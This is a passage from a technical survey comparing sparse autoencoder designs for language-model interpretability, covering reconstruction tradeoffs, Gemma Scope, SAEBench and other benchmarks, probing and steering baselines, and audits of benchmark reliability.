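DeepMind's July data confirmed the pattern and extended it to JumpReLU. When the team counted latents active on more than 10% of tokens, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had more than gated SAEs, and JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. With a 1% cutoff, however, gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU, and considerably more among the SAEs with the highest fidelity.

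Latents active on more than 10% of tokens never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 78 of 131,072, so a random sample of the dictionary would almost never include one. But each adds more than 0.1 to L0, so 70 of them would account for more than 7 active latents on an average token. In an SAE with an L0 of 50, that is more than 14% of the active latents.

These very frequent latents may also explain part of the gap in fidelity. The DeepMind team expected that a change to the loss could remove them from JumpReLU SAEs, but warned that this might move JumpReLU's frontier back towards that of gated SAEs. They suggested that gated SAEs could already be close to the best possible without very frequent latents. If so, JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs comes partly from using latents that are harder to interpret, which the frontier alone does not show.

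### Human and automated ratings

The labs knew that a better frontier did not guarantee more readable latents. In the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge 342 latents, 150 from Pythia and 192 from Gemma. Raters saw the latents in random order without knowing which SAE they came from. They looked for an explanation of each latent's behaviour, especially on the text where it was most active, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent was interpretable.

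Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average than the baseline's, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26. The one-sided test of whether gated latents were more interpretable gave p = .060, meaning that a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time if they were no more interpretable. The team concluded that gated latents were at least comparable to the baseline's but could not say whether they were better.

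Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the rating exercise in July with gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They chose 81 SAEs with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150, and five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, which gave 405 ratings. The three designs had similar distributions of answers. With 135 ratings per design, a "yes" share near one half would have a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the result rules out a large difference but not a modest one.

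An automated study covered far more latents, 1,000 in each of 154 SAEs. The team showed Google's Gemini Flash model text on which a latent was active, along with the activation values, and had it write an explanation. Gemini Flash then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the team computed the correlation between the predicted and true values.

The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated, but correlations varied far more between latents of the same design than between the two designs' averages. As a control, the team scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights. Its correlations were much lower but still clearly above zero on average, so a positive score alone is weak evidence that training has found a meaningful latent.

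The method has two weaknesses. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, although it did not see the true values again. An explanation that fits those passages but fails elsewhere could therefore score well. The averages also pool SAEs with very different L0 values, which could hide differences at any one sparsity level.

Anthropic tried a different approach in August 2024, using its Claude 3 Haiku model as the judge. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude examples of text that activated a latent, followed by two sentences that were as alike as possible except that only one involved a particular concept. Claude had to pick which sentence activated the latent. In another test, Anthropic gave Claude examples for two latents, and Claude had to pick which latent a new passage would activate. Guessing would be right half the time in either test.

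The team compared six SAE variants, each with about 260,000 latents, on a medium-sized model. The newer variants beat the standard L1 design, but the differences among them were too small for the tests to resolve. The team advised choosing between them for other reasons, such as ease of use and how well they scale. Because the team added each paper's main change to its own recipe instead of copying the original set-ups, the results are better evidence about the ideas than about the exact published methods.

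Anthropic's choice of tests was somewhat circular. The team kept tests whose scores rose as the training loss fell in standard SAEs, because it already believed that a lower loss meant better latents. The tests can still reveal when a new variant reconstructs well but has unreadable latents, but they are weaker evidence that reconstruction and readability go together in general.

The August results also help explain why Anthropic returned to a tanh penalty in its 2025 recipe. In its earlier experiment, tanh had produced many uninterpretable high-frequency latents. In August, tanh SAEs had about as many of these latents as the other new variants and were roughly as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the April 2024 changes to its training recipe had fixed the problem, but it ran no experiments to find out which change was responsible.

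### Gemma Scope and other open collections

Most researchers outside the large labs could not afford to train SAEs at this scale, but Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope gave them a ready-made set. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, together containing over 30 million latents, and released most of them at several levels of sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. The SAEs covered three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B model. Their widths ranged from about 16,000 to 1 million latents.

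Each SAE trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The project used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing the activations was still far cheaper than running the language model again for each new SAE.

In the evaluation, fidelity depended on both the SAE's position in the model and the text. Normalised squared error was roughly similar across the three sites, but SAEs on the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more. The team's explanation is that all later layers read from the residual stream, so a small error there affects them all, while a single attention or MLP layer contributes only a small part of the total. Of the datasets tested, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the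 multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, perhaps because they were trained mostly on English.

Wider SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0. However, some of their extra latents may be narrower versions of those in smaller SAEs (feature splitting), so better reconstruction does not necessarily mean that an SAE has found more concepts. The team also found a cluster of latents that activated very frequently at every width it examined.

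SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on the version tuned to follow instructions. They raised its prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model did, so researchers studying chat models could often use the base SAEs unchanged.

In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which it trained with a penalty on latents that activate too often. It had proposed this kind of change to the loss in July 2024.

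*Llama Scope* (2024) describes another large collection, 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a modified version of TopK. The modified version takes the length of each decoder direction into account when ranking latents, so that the top k are those that contribute most to the output, and it changes k gradually during training. After training, the team converted the SAEs to JumpReLU, so both collections provide JumpReLU SAEs, although the two teams trained them differently.

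## Tests of whether better reconstruction gives more useful features

In June 2024, OpenAI pointed out that an SAE could score perfectly on both sparsity and fidelity and still explain nothing. An SAE with an infinite dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. Only one latent would be active per token, giving an L0 of 1, and reconstruction would be exact. But each latent would only identify one activation, without showing which concepts that activation combines. Loss recovered was also a poor guide, as OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE had shown.

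### OpenAI's alternative measures

Gao and colleagues therefore tried measures that depend on the latents themselves. For the first, they collected 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text. For each task they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each latent's activations separately and kept the best result. In GPT-2 small, TopK latents generally scored better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. The measure takes little compute, but it relies on researchers knowing which concepts a model ought to contain.

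The second measure tests explanations for both recall and precision. Suppose a latent is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every case in which the latent is active, but its precision is poor because it also covers many in which the latent is inactive. Automated scores at the time depended mostly on recall, so this explanation could score well. Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a cheaper program that describes each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. Its explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. The team took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

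For the third test, the team switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread across the model's predictions for the next few tokens. The score is the square of the sum of the effects' sizes, divided by the sum of their squares. If only one of four outputs changes, the score is 1, and if all four change equally, it is 4. Switching off a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the outputs, compared with 60% for switching off a residual-stream coordinate.

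Wider SAEs generally did better on all these measures, but the effect of raising L0 varied. With more active latents, the token-pattern explanations got worse, while the probes improved and the effects of switching off a latent became more concentrated. The last two trends reversed when L0 came close to the dimension of the residual stream. The best point on the frontier therefore depends on what the SAE is for.

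### A steering test on a known circuit

One early experiment found that SAE designs with better tradeoffs between reconstruction and sparsity were more useful. It tested them on a task in which GPT-2 small has to work out that John is giving the book to Mary. Researchers already understood in detail how the model does this, so the experimenters could build directions for each name by hand and use them as a standard. They then tried to change Mary to Mike inside the model by exchanging only two SAE latents.

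Gated SAEs made these edits more accurately than L1-trained ones and came close to the handmade directions. TopK SAEs limited to three active latents then beat the gated ones in most of the tests. This order matches OpenAI's frontier comparison. Among the L1 and gated SAEs, however, sparsity predicted the quality of the edits better than fidelity did. The evidence also covers only one task, and the SAEs were trained only on sentences from that task.

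### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs on two small language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and scored them on eight metrics.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts well with the SAE's output in place |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can explain a latent and then predict which texts activate it |
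| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents suffice to detect a concept |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent has gaps that more specific latents fill |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
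| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents harms only the classifier for that class |

The seven designs were ReLU, gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing (a modified L1 penalty) and Matryoshka, which Bussmann and colleagues had proposed in December 2024.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. DeepMind had also found gated SAEs behind TopK and JumpReLU, but in its tests JumpReLU was level with TopK or slightly ahead. The order of TopK and JumpReLU may depend on the training set-up, which differed in several ways. For example, DeepMind used a larger model and 16 times as many training tokens. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences between designs nearly disappeared.

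The architectures ranked differently on the other metrics than on fidelity. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka came first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, although it was fifth of seven on fidelity. P-annealing consistently beat gated SAEs on absorption, although gated SAEs reconstructed better. The old ReLU design had the best single-latent probing scores of all, at an L0 above 200.

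### Feature absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption shows how training for sparsity can damage a latent. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept needs two active latents on a token about a pig. It can use only one by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower, so the SAE achieves a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. But anyone who uses the mammal latent to find mammals will miss tokens about pigs.

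SAEBench measures feature absorption with a spelling task. A latent for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them but not on the rest, because more specific latents have absorbed the first-letter information. Anthropic described a similar problem in August 2024, in which a latent that seems to stand for flowers may be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. For example, its first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then its first 4,000, then all 16,000, with the training loss adding up the three errors. The smallest dictionary has no room for a latent specific to pigs, so if its mammal latent were off for pigs, the mammal part of the activation would be missing and the error would rise. General latents therefore have to stay active on specific cases. This makes the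 reconstruction less accurate, because another design could use those active latents to reduce the error.

Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. They also found that most other designs got worse on these two metrics as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, even though fidelity improved. Undertraining could explain part of this decline, since the wider SAEs were trained on no more data than the narrow ones. Matryoshka had no SCR advantage in the smaller language model, Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less well.

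### Comparisons with simple baselines

A better SAE may still be worse than a simpler tool. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, comparing probes trained on Gemma Scope latents with five standard methods applied directly to Gemma 2 9B's activations. They chose methods using validation data, rather than picking the best SAE after the fact, and asked whether having SAE probes among the options improved the results.

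With plentiful data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The team then tried conditions in which they expected a small set of meaningful latents to help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage there either.

A latent for the phrase "living room" detected it almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the team translated the phrase into French, the score fell to 0.64, which showed that the latent represented the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

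Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes when they combined information from all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar. Their SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets when they read the last token alone, but on 19.6% when they took each latent's maximum over the whole text and the baselines still read only the last token. When the baselines could use the whole text too, the SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets.

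The same paper compared eight SAE designs, from the 2023 original to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the paper, the team concluded that better reconstruction did not seem to have led to better probing results.

*AxBench* (2025) found a similar result for steering, which means changing a model's internal activations so that its answers involve a chosen concept. SAEs did worse than prompting, and worse than adding the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this. They used labelled examples to choose and label latents, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark. This suggests that much of the problem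 was finding the right latent. However, relying on labelled examples gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they need no labels. They also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, the team that designed gated and JumpReLU SAEs published its own negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

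The team also trained ordinary linear probes on SAE reconstructions, and these too did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations. The SAEs apparently discarded information that mattered for the task. Reconstruction fidelity therefore has some bearing on usefulness, but the average error does not show which information is missing.

Smith and colleagues deprioritised basic SAE research and speculated that the field had put too much effort into it. They asked researchers still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving the sparsity-reconstruction frontier and more on fixing specific defects, and praised Matryoshka SAEs as an example. They also criticised the usual practice of averaging interpretability scores over randomly chosen latents, because it gives little weight to the few latents that are active very often and are hard to interpret. Weighting each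 latent by how often it is active would correct this.

They still saw some use for SAEs. SAE latents had helped them quickly discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell the examples apart. Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes, such as using a latent to find mislabelled sentences in a standard grammar dataset. Ordinary probes could find the same errors, but the SAE tools made the work easier.

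A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that even an ideal SAE might lose these comparisons, because a supervised probe can use whatever direction best separates the labelled examples, while an SAE is meant to find the concepts the model itself uses. The commenter saw SAEs as tools for discovering things nobody knew to look for, and probing tests as weak evidence of how well they do that. A respondent accepted the point for anyone who wants SAEs only for discovery, but still took the results as evidence against their wider usefulness.

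Anthropic uses SAEs for discovery, and its June 2026 research notes describe them as a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers start from a worrying transcript and look for important active latents, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations or more, many of them about syntax or particular words.

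### Random baselines

Other researchers questioned the metrics themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on language models with randomized weights. In many settings, the latents got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The reason may be that words in text recur in sparse patterns that even a random network passes on. A simple measure of complexity did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models but not random ones, latents in later layers depended less on single tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

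Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact but restricted what the SAE could learn. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the RAVEL editing test.

Some of these baselines were more random than others. In reconstruction and editing, the close matches came from the least restricted baseline, which let each decoder direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point and so left considerable room for learning. With frozen directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and its editing score fell to around 0.6. Sparse probing is the most worrying case, because on this test even frozen directions could match a trained SAE. Among tens of thousands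 of latents, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

### Synthetic data with known features

No one knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can generate artificial activations from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%.

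*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features depend on others, as "pig" depends on "mammal". Matryoshka recovered the true features best despite its poor reconstruction. This is the opposite of Korznikov's result, possibly because Korznikov's data lacked the hierarchy that Matryoshka's nested dictionaries are meant to handle. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal.

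Matching pursuit gave the clearest evidence against relying on reconstruction. This design picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction of all the designs but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved further and its recovery got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

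Even the best SAEs detected the true features with an F1 of only about 0.88, a score that combines precision and recall, while supervised probes averaged 0.974. These features were linear directions by construction, so the possibility that language models store concepts in some other form cannot explain the gap.

### The 2026 audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin, a coauthor of both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, checked whether SAEBench's metrics could be trusted. Chanin reran the metrics with different random seeds, tracked them during training, and compared three of them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

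SCR and TPP failed as measures of SAE quality. Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. At TPP's standard setting of 10 removed latents, its scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on.

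The other metrics did better but were often too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs. On one Gemma Scope SAE, single-latent sparse probing scores varied so much between runs that only differences above about 0.035 were reliable. The threshold was only 0.004 for a newer version based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, which Chanin found to be the most reliable metric overall. But no quality metric separated SAEs as cleanly as squared error did, which may help explain why developers kept optimising reconstruction.

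The audit discredits most of the evidence for Matryoshka from SCR and TPP, as well as the finding that other designs get worse at SCR as they grow. Matryoshka's other three wins, on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, have better support, to varying degrees. Sparse probing tracked the true features on synthetic data, but small differences in the original version may be noise. RAVEL's overall score was stable between runs, but Chanin could not check it against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model. The audit did not cover absorption, which measures one defect rather than general quality.

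SAEBench's broader conclusion that the frontier does not reliably predict other qualities does not depend on the two failed metrics. Absorption scores rank the SAEs differently than fidelity does. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs recover the most features despite reconstructing poorly, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but recover fewer.
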